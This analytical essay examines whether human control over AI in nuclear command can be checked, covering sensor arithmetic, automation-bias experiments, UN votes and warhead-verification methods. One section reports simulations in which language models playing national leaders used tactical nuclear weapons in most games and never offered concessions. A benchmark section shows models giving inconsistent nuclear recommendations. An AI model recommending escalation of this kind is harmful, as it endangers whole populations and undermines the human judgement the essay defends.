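To judge a warning, an officer has to combine the sensor reading with how likely an attack was beforehand. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of an attack at the moment of a reading is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time.

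If 1,000 out of ten million such moments involve a real attack, the sensor gives a warning in 990 of them. It also gives a warning in 9,999 of the 9,999,000 moments with no attack. That makes 10,989 warnings, of which about 9% are real. An officer who knew only that the sensor catches 99% of attacks could easily take a warning to mean that an attack was almost certain.

A second sensor that has the same error rates but fails for unrelated reasons would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks and only ten of the 9,999 false alarms. If both sensors give a warning, the chance of an attack is about 99%. But a second display fed by the same software would repeat every one of the 9,999 false alarms, so the chance would stay at 9%, however many officers looked at it.

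| Evidence in the invented example | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives a warning | About 9% |
| A second display, fed by the same software, agrees | About 9% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | About 99% |
| A second, independent sensor shows nothing | About 0.1% |
| A second sensor agrees, but shares one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms | About 49% |

The last row may be the most useful for real systems, which are rarely fully independent or identical. Even a small overlap in their possible causes of error removes most of the benefit of a second reading.

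The same arithmetic applies to the person who approves the warning. If an officer confirms every alert, his approval adds no information. It adds information only if he is less likely to confirm a false alarm than a real one, and for that he needs evidence or knowledge that did not come from the software.

The starting estimate matters just as much. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100 before the warning, as a government might believe in a severe crisis, a single warning would raise it to about 91%. Choosing that starting number is a political judgement. Agahi doubts that AI systems have the context to make it, since a system can be good at detecting launches but unable to tell whether a launch is a threat.

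### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in a security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail in pictures of aircraft to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

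Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and the researchers decided at random whether the AI's advice was right. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%.

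The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But the researchers counted everyone who did not switch to the AI's answer as rejecting it, which seems to include people who had been right from the start. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' results are encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think training helps explain them, although they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task was also very different from missile warning. No lives depended on the answers, and the cadets could see the evidence for themselves, whereas an officer may see only a processed warning.

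Some of the findings are more worrying for nuclear command. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but officers would presumably be told that a nuclear warning system had passed every test. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which the study cites, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A warning system that is almost always right may therefore be the hardest to doubt, whereas Petrov doubted his partly because it was new.

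The experiment also could not measure errors in which a system gives no alert and its operators do nothing. Software that discards false missile tracks could cause such errors, because an officer who never sees a track cannot question its removal.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading. So a high rate of refusals would not prove that human control was working, because officers need to accept the system's true warnings as well as reject its false ones.

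### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raise a different problem because they can advise on what to do as well as on what is happening. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other or copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns.

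On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 steps, described in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

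In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a strike on a military target short of all-out war. Claude used one in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. (The paper separately reports that both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95% of games.) All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from GPT-5.2 moves that the accident rule had made more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

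The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often a real government, with or without AI advice, would use nuclear weapons. No person could overrule the models, and the models had no early-warning data to assess. Some of the instructions strongly encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The scoring also favoured escalation, because territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further that turn. The most serious nuclear threats counted for much less unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with statistical confidence.

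The effect of deadlines is probably more relevant to nuclear command than the headline figure. GPT-5.2 rarely used a nuclear weapon in games without a deadline, but it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline could give very different advice in a crisis.

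A larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models.

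Part of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Payne's players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half the games would have included it. The rest probably comes from Payne's scenarios and scoring, and from models reacting to each other over many turns, whereas Jensen's models answered single multiple-choice questions. Jensen's benchmark has no human answers, so it can't be used to tell whether the models are more or less cautious than officials would be.

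The models' inconsistency matters more to a president's advisers. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also recommended nuclear options an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may reflect real strategy. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

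An official who saw only one recommendation would not know that a second request might have produced the opposite. If he approved it without asking again, he would be accepting a partly random result, but the state could still say that he had made the decision.

### Measuring the risk, or tracing the influence

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security. Operators may trust a system too much or distrust it when speed matters, and errors may spread through connected systems without anyone noticing. Saltini and Pan want governments to limit the risk of an accidental launch directly, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations. In 1986 the US nuclear regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation. For accidental launches, they suggest,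 as an example, keeping the chance below 1 in 10 million a year.

Engineers would estimate that chance with an "event tree", which traces what could happen after a failure. In one example, an AI system reports a threat that does not exist. Backup systems might correct the data, or officers might check it against the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false data becomes the basis for strike recommendations. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path to an accidental launch and add up the results.

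If such a false report occurred once a year, meeting the target would require all the safeguards together to fail less than once in ten million times. A human check that failed 8% of the time, as the cadets' did with aircraft, would reduce the risk only about twelvefold, so the other safeguards could fail no more than about once in 800,000 times. This calculation assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, which is often untrue when systems share software.

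Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. But a numerical target could not replace those promises, because on its own it would let a state remove people from the process if the state's own calculations showed that software was safer. Other governments would also have to take those calculations on trust.

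Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who founded the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, is more doubtful about modelling. Writing for the Arms Control Association, he says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. If he is right, an event tree would omit some of the paths that matter most.

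Shanahan worries most about AI outside the formal nuclear system, such as the general-purpose models that intelligence analysts may use. By the time an assessment reaches the president, nobody may know that AI helped to write it. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An enemy could also exploit channels outside the formal system, for example with a fake recording of a military leader. The president's advisers could follow every rule for nuclear command and still rely on false information.

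He is equally wary of people who dismiss machine output and trust their instincts. He wants governments to study in detail how AI in one system could affect the others, including by deliberately trying to make the systems fail. Saltini and Pan would also use such studies, but they would want a numerical result.

### Could software give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning think it could make human judgement more meaningful by giving people better information sooner. Generals and former officials have made this case using the term "decision space". Agahi describes how software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Even Shanahan accepts that better warning could make nuclear crises more stable, although he thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement are likely to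 outweigh this benefit.

Better software could help. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the chance that a warning signals a real attack from 9% to about 50%. It is less clear whether better software would have caught the historical errors. Fault-detecting software might have detected the strange numbers in 1980. But the 1979 data came from a simulated attack, so software that looked for a realistic attack might have classified it as real.

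Software that combined satellite and radar readings could also introduce the same error into both, which would defeat the purpose of having two kinds of sensor. Two mediocre but independent sensors are more useful than one much better sensor. In the example, they would give 99%, against 50% for a single improved sensor. The combined system would be an improvement only if officers could still see each sensor's data separately.

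Faster analysis also does not guarantee a leader more time to think. Kahn and colleagues describe how US Central Command reportedly used AI during the 2026 war with Iran to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The military used much of the time it saved to strike faster, which helped it attack thousands of targets in a short period. A missile attack is different because the time of impact is fixed, so each minute saved in analysis could go to the president. But commanders could also use that time to put forces on alert or prepare more options, and a faster system might lead them to expect a faster answer.

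### What a check would have to cover

A foreign inspector who watched an officer press a button would learn almost nothing about whether the officer's approval mattered. The inspector would need to know what else the officer could see, including whether he could reach a radar site directly, as staff did in 1979, or would see the same processed data on another screen. A promise to use two sources would mean little if one company's software prepared both readings. The check would also have to cover any AI-written intelligence that reached the president's advisers, and officials would first have to know that it existed.

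Requiring a second reading is also useless as a safeguard if the procedure leaves no time to get one. Six minutes were enough in 1979 because people at the sensor sites could answer the telephone and say that they saw nothing. Inspectors would need to know how long each step takes in realistic drills and how long the president has left at the end.

Training is easier to assess, because a military can test it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence systems, and concluded that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. A military could give its warning officers a mix of true and false alerts without telling them which were which. The results would show whether their approval depended on the evidence. The test would have to include realistic false alerts and attacks that the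 software had missed, or it would measure only the easier part of the officers' job.

Finally, officers must be free to say no. A military can remove that freedom without taking anyone out of the loop, for example by ordering staff to accept any warning that the software rates as highly reliable. Kahn and colleagues point out that this would be the organisation's failure, not the individual officer's. Punishing people who delay would have a similar effect. Petrov received no reward for being right, and he later said his superiors had reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. A written rule that lets officers reject a warning would be some evidence of real control, but records of officers who had done so without harming their careers would be much better evidence.

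## Why no nuclear state has offered a check

To check human control properly, a foreign government would need to know what warning the officers see, how long they have to decide and whether they can refuse. No nuclear-armed state has offered this information. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked for far less, a voluntary account of national policies, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

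### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. Mexico introduced the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta.

In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications until they eliminate nuclear weapons. The second urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out those policies, "without prejudice to national security". The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's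 agenda for 2026.

General Assembly resolutions like this one do not bind states, and Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft created no new mechanism or process. A government could have satisfied the second paragraph with a page of policy that left out everything sensitive.

The first paragraph went further than the 2022 pledge in one respect. The pledge covers actions critical to informing and executing a decision, while the Assembly demanded control over the command systems as a whole. A cautious lawyer might have worried that this included routine message traffic. But the sponsors quoted the nuclear states' own words in the preamble, including the Lima sentence and most of the pledge that Britain and France had affirmed, and both countries still voted against the text.

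The final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The draft had passed the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament, by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed it there (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China, India and Pakistan abstained.

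In a separate vote, the Assembly also approved the paragraph on returning to the subject in 2026, by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will.

| State | Vote on 80/23 | Its public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Britain | Against | The 2022 pledge, and political control of its weapons at all times |
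| France | Against | The 2022 pledge |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" |
| China | Abstained | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Abstained | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports "meaningful human control" of decisions on use |
| Israel | Against | None listed by the Arms Control Association |
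| North Korea | Against | None listed by the Arms Control Association |

### The reasons they gave

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France said on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States that the draft did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 commitment almost word for word.

That is a weak reason for voting no. Australia also wanted more about AI's benefits and voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, although it thought the sponsors had not explained what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, according to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained for the sake of balance. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in search of common ground, and that the nuclear states still did not support it.

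Russia gave a fuller explanation in the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and that mainly countries with nuclear weapons should discuss it because it involves extremely sensitive matters. He also called the draft premature, arguing that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control and that any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to many interpretations.

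Russia had made a similar objection in December 2024, in comments to the UN on military AI. It called human control an important constraint, but opposed putting "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and several similar phrases into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia's own phrase for its nuclear forces, a "decisive role" for human judgment, has no definition either.

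In comments to the UN, Pakistan supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to do the same. Russia rejects the term "meaningful human control". India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan, India and China all spoke to explain their votes on the resolution. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that did.

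### What happened in 2026

The five nuclear-weapon states had another opportunity at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). These conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so even the weakened passage on human control in the last draft was not adopted. The five powers also consult one another in closed meetings, which outsiders usually learn about only when a participant chooses to describe them.

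In June, states met in Geneva for three days to exchange views on military AI, the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). It was informal and had no power to set rules.

The General Assembly's disarmament committee took up nuclear weapons again in October. India's delegate, Manish Tewari, said AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times (2026). India also said it was prepared to turn its promise never to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement, but it made no similar offer on human control. Neither News India Times nor Jiji Press mentions a successor to resolution 80/23, though each covered only part of the session.

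### What an inspector could learn

The most obvious reason to refuse inspections is that they could help an enemy. An inspector who read the code that sorts missile warnings would learn which signals it ignores, and the inspector's government could design an attack to produce those signals. An inspector who read the code that reroutes launch orders around damaged links would learn which links matter most.

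Inspecting even harmless uses of AI could expose secrets. Lin suggests that software could continuously evaluate the people who handle US nuclear weapons, flagging debts, drinking, drug use or mental illness for human review. This might strengthen human control, but a foreign inspector who saw the system working could learn which officers were vulnerable to blackmail.

The record partly supports this explanation. Under New START, the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors onto missile bases for years, but none of the treaty's limits applied to command posts or their software. American officials also talk openly about launch crews, codes and procedures while keeping targets and network details secret. They seem to have decided that they can safely describe the process but not let outsiders inspect the equipment.

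But fear of exposure cannot explain the votes on resolution 80/23. The resolution's second paragraph let each state withhold whatever it considered sensitive, and there would be no inspections.

### Keeping an enemy guessing

A state may also want its rivals to be unsure how it would retaliate. An enemy planning to kill a country's leaders has to consider who else could order a launch. If inspectors confirmed that only certain people could give or carry out the order, the enemy would have a better idea of whom to kill and which communication links to cut.

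Governments have protected this kind of uncertainty before. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. Britain keeps the contents of its letters of last resort secret, though their existence is public.

This explanation fits Russia better than the three Western powers. The United States, Britain and France have said publicly that humans will take part in carrying out a decision, which would rule out fully automatic retaliation if they mean it. Russia has never said so. Its phrase about the "decisive role" of human judgment is compatible with a system in which sensors and rockets do nearly everything once a few officers approve.

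China's wider views on transparency may also help explain why it has not offered a check. In the 2025 debate on a Japanese disarmament resolution, China's delegate argued that openness should be voluntary and should take account of differences in arsenal size, nuclear policy and security conditions. A country with a smaller arsenal has more to lose if a rival learns where its missiles are and how its orders reach them. Still, China's concern for secrecy did not stop it from affirming human control at Lima.

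### No agreed breach

Russia's complaint about definitions is partly justified. Nobody has settled whether using a warning filter or a ranked list of strike options breaks the 2022 pledge, and an inspector cannot report a violation of a rule that each side interprets differently.

However, states usually settle definitions by negotiating. Under New START, the two governments counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more, because this gave both sides the same rule. Negotiators could similarly agree, for example, to count it as a breach if a launch order can reach a missile without at least two people acting on it. That rule would cover only part of the 2022 pledge, but two governments could agree on what it means.

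No such negotiation has begun, so the lack of a definition partly results from the states' reluctance. Russia's position also makes the problem hard to solve. At the same 2025 session, it opposed a UN group of scientific experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, saying that states should not design verification methods before they know what a treaty will require. The United States also voted against the group, citing the cost in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). In committee, 167 states voted for the group and only those two voted against.

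### Showing that something does not exist

Even an honest government would struggle to prove that nothing bypasses its launch crews.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this differs from counting warheads. Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than declared, and inspectors open one randomly chosen missile on each of 18 visits a year. They have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of finding at least one violation. Now suppose a state has hidden a forbidden function in one of the roughly 250 systems that support US nuclear command, and inspectors can examine 18 of them a year. Their chance of examining the right one is 18 in 250, about 7%, and Lin doubts they would recognise the function if they did.

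The difference is how much a state must cheat to benefit. A single missile carrying too many warheads gives it almost no advantage, so it would have to break the rule in many places, but one automatic link would be enough to break a promise of human control.

Inspectors sometimes look for things that a state says do not exist. When the International Atomic Energy Agency searches for undeclared nuclear material, it can find microscopic uranium particles by wiping surfaces with cloth, but software leaves no such residue.

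Neither France nor Russia mentioned this problem when explaining its vote. It probably matters more in discouraging governments from offering a check, since a government that opened its command posts would take a real risk and its rivals could still reasonably doubt its promise.

### Little demand for a check

Governments may also see no need for a check because they expect leaders to want to keep control anyway. A president who let software launch missiles would give up his greatest power. Even the Soviet military, which feared a surprise attack, apparently never removed the last officers from Perimeter's bunker.

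The diplomatic record fits this well. American officials spent two years seeking a promise from China, and Sullivan's account gives no sign that they asked for a way to check it. In its own explanation of its votes in 2025, the United States complained at length about China's nuclear build-up and Russia's new weapons, and called on other countries to press both governments for arms control talks. Its only comment on AI in nuclear command came in the joint statement that France delivered.

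Most of the pressure comes from countries without nuclear weapons. Australia's delegate described the resolution as a signal of demand for human control and for transparency about nuclear policy. These countries can vote for resolutions but have little to offer nuclear states in return. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, rivalry, and uneven commitments among the resolution's main limitations.

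Low demand doesn't prove that a check would be pointless, because officials may not ask for one they think they could never get. A leader who wants to keep the final decision may or may not want people to assess the warnings that lead up to it, and military commanders have often said that they want more automation in that assessment.

### Freedom to use AI elsewhere

The American government has been the most explicit about its fear of wider limits. At the same session, the Assembly adopted a second, broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Bjertén and Varella report that this time its delegation warned of a global regime that would impose central control over the technology and over American "warfighters",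 and called trying to settle AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this stance to President Trump's call to win a "race" for AI dominance and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work.

Britain and France do not fit this explanation. They neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained on it, yet they voted against the nuclear one. Their concern seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons, or they may have wanted to vote with their American ally. Their joint statement does not make clear which.

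The American concern has some basis, because it's hard to draw a line around nuclear command. Lin gives the example of an AI system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If those satellites also served the other side's nuclear forces, their owner might fear that a nuclear strike was coming. The AI would be outside nuclear command, and a rule that covered it would also limit conventional warfare.

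### Enough openness to catch cheating, but not too much

Several of these explanations fit together in a theory from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Two rivals who both build weapons could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreeing to build fewer, yet such agreements are unusual. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring creates a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side must reveal enough for the other to catch cheating, but not so much that the other could use what it learns to attack. Often no amount of openness meets both conditions.

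One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to places that also mattered to the regime's survival. The United States could use what they learned there against the regime, so Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where he had no weapons to hide.

Their formal model is more elaborate, but simple algebra shows the logic. Let G be what a state gains by cheating without being caught, L what it loses if its rival catches it, and p the chance of being caught. A state expects no net gain from cheating if p × L is at least as large as (1 − p) × G, which means p must be at least G ÷ (G + L). The inspected state will accept openness only while the damage to its security is smaller than the benefit of the deal. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to reach that minimum p stays within this limit.

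| Invented example | Gain from cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on warheads | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Human control, when leaders want it anyway | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Human control, when leaders fear a surprise attack on the capital | 30 | 10 | 75% |

In the second row, where trust is high, even a weak check would be good enough, but it would be worth very little. If leaders want control anyway, their rivals already expect them to keep it, so a small risk to the command system could easily outweigh the benefit of confirming it. In the third row, where trust is low, a check would be valuable, but it would have to be so intrusive that leaders who already feared a surprise attack would be the least likely to accept it.

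The loss from being caught may also be smaller than the table assumes. A state that discovers its rival has too many warheads can build more of its own, but it gains nothing by copying a rival's automated launch system. It would probably respond to automation only with protests and perhaps a cancelled summit. If L in the second row were 1 instead of 10, the required chance of detection would rise from 9% to 50%.

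New START worked because inspections gave each country useful information without exposing the other to much risk. The number of warheads on a missile matters a great deal, but knowing it does not make the missile much easier for a rival to destroy. The two countries also already watched each other's silos by satellite, so inspections revealed less than they would have in a more secretive age.

### Too little evidence, or too much exposure

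In Coe and Vaynman's account, more openness makes cheating easier to catch but is risky for the inspected state. Lin, by contrast, thinks verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, because a determined state could disguise what its code is for. If he's right, a country could accept every risk of letting inspectors in and still not convince them.

If exposure is the obstacle, a tool that confirmed one fact and hid everything else would help, and scientists have developed cryptographic methods of this kind for warheads. But there may be no single fact for such a tool to confirm if Lin is right.

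Both can be right about different stages of a launch. Key switches and crews are easy to recognise, so the main obstacle to showing them is what else a visitor might see. Warning software is closer to Lin's case, because an inspector could read all of a machine-learning program and still be unable to predict how it would behave in a crisis.

Lin's argument about verification also begins with a harder kind of agreement, one limiting AI that could help one state destroy another's nuclear forces, for example by finding its submarines. Countries would have to give up something useful and trust their rivals to do the same. A promise to keep people in charge of launches requires a government to give up much less, so it can last with weaker evidence of compliance. Lin concludes that any limit on AI in nuclear command would be unverifiable. That is probably correct if verification means the confidence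 that New START gave, but less persuasive if a government needs only some reason to think that cheating is unlikely.

### Does the promise need a check?

Lin prefers self-restraint to international agreements. He thinks governments can reduce the risks from their own use of AI by favouring applications where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and staff can check it against a known correct answer. He also wants the rest of the system to keep working if the AI fails. A state has good reasons to follow this advice whatever its rivals do, just as the United States had good reason to aim its missiles at the ocean in 1994.

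Those who think no check is needed can also argue that if Washington had demanded inspections, Beijing would probably have rejected the Lima sentence, and there would be no public commitment to hold either government to. The sentence Beijing accepted asked only for an affirmation.

This argument is strong when applied to the launch decision but much weaker for warning and advice, where a government may sincerely believe that automation makes it safer. Self-interest does not protect a government from a mistake it does not recognise. Lin says that a leader who approved the recommendation of a fully automated chain would technically be in the loop, but calls this "hardly reassuring". Saltini and Pan's warning about false security also applies.

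False comfort could also lead governments to misread one another in a crisis. Suppose Chinese warning software misidentifies a rocket test as an attack, and Chinese forces go on alert within minutes. An American president who trusted the Lima sentence might assume that Chinese leaders had weighed the evidence and chosen to escalate. If he knew that software had done most of the assessment, he might call Beijing before putting his own forces on alert.

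## Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design, and what carries over

A nuclear state could prove very little without opening its command posts, but opening them would risk giving away secrets. Physicists have made more progress on the same conflict in warhead inspections. If a treaty required a state to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors would want to know that each sealed container entering the plant held a real one, but the state could not let them look inside, because that would reveal the design. Showing the design to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would also breach the NPT.

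### A box with two lights

In 2007 Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only a yes or no. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described the first version in a working paper for that year's NPT conference. A detector next to the object's container records the energies of the gamma rays coming out, which differ between radioactive materials. An electronic unit compares these energies with those expected from the declared material and shows a green light if they match or a red light if they don't. It then immediately deletes the measurements.

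The two countries tried it in June 2009 at a mock weapons plant in Norway, where they swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling one of its ten remaining bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", the country sending inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium, and both prototypes worked.

An inspector has little reason to trust a green light on a box that the other side controls. The designers therefore used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before use, inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module, then examine the removed one for alterations. After use, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is the one a suspicious inspector would most want to see.

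By 2015 the box could check whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, was above an agreed threshold without revealing the ratio, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The team tested it in 2012 on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland and then improved its accuracy. They also wrote the same analysis in two programming languages to see which version a distrustful partner could check more easily. The two governments still described the box as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

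Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explain that trust is hard to establish because the host has to be sure that the box leaks nothing and the inspector has to be sure that its result is genuine. If the host supplies the box, it may contain a hidden switch that turns the light green, so they suggest that the inspector could supply it. The host would run the test inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, keep the box, take it apart if he wished, and release the result only when satisfied. Even then, a dishonest inspector could have designed the box to encode a secret in its sequence of passes and failures.

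Agreed thresholds also help a host cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the threshold knows exactly which fakes will pass. They preferred to compare each item with a genuine warhead, which is a stricter test but involves more sensitive data.

### A picture that comes out blank

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s for mathematical claims. Their 2012 paper illustrated the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks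 them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left it for last.

*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014) proposed a zero-knowledge method for checking warheads with neutrons. Calculations suggested that it could reliably tell genuine warheads from altered ones. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on real objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

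Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They have no electronics, so neither side can tamper with a circuit or hide a transmitter in one. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, perhaps one that the inspector has picked from a missile in service. They also agree on the number of bubbles that each detector should contain at the end.
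2. With the inspector out of the room, the host exposes each detector to neutrons until it contains the "complement" of the warhead's image. This means the agreed total minus the bubbles that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and the neutron energy, then assigns the prepared sets of detectors at random to the reference warhead and the items under inspection.
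4. The host exposes the items to the neutron beam while both sides measure its output with their own instruments.
5. Both sides count the bubbles in every detector.

In the experiment, an inch of steel weakened the beam by 44% and an inch of aluminium by 27%. If the agreed total were 1,200 bubbles, a detector behind the steel would gain 672, so the host would load it with 528 beforehand. A detector behind the aluminium would gain 876, so the host would load it with 324. The inspector would then see 1,200 in every detector. If a cheating host had left out the steel, the detector meant to sit behind it would show about 1,728.

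The counts also vary at random, by about 35 either way for a total of 1,200, and this variation must not reveal anything about the object. The host loads the detectors with neutrons too, so both parts of the count vary at random and their sum has the same spread everywhere. The inspector therefore sees nothing she could not have predicted before she arrived. If the host could instead load an exact number of bubbles, such as 528, all the randomness would come from the neutrons that passed through the object. The spread would then be about 26 behind steel and 30 behind aluminium, and over many inspections the inspector might tell the two metals apart.

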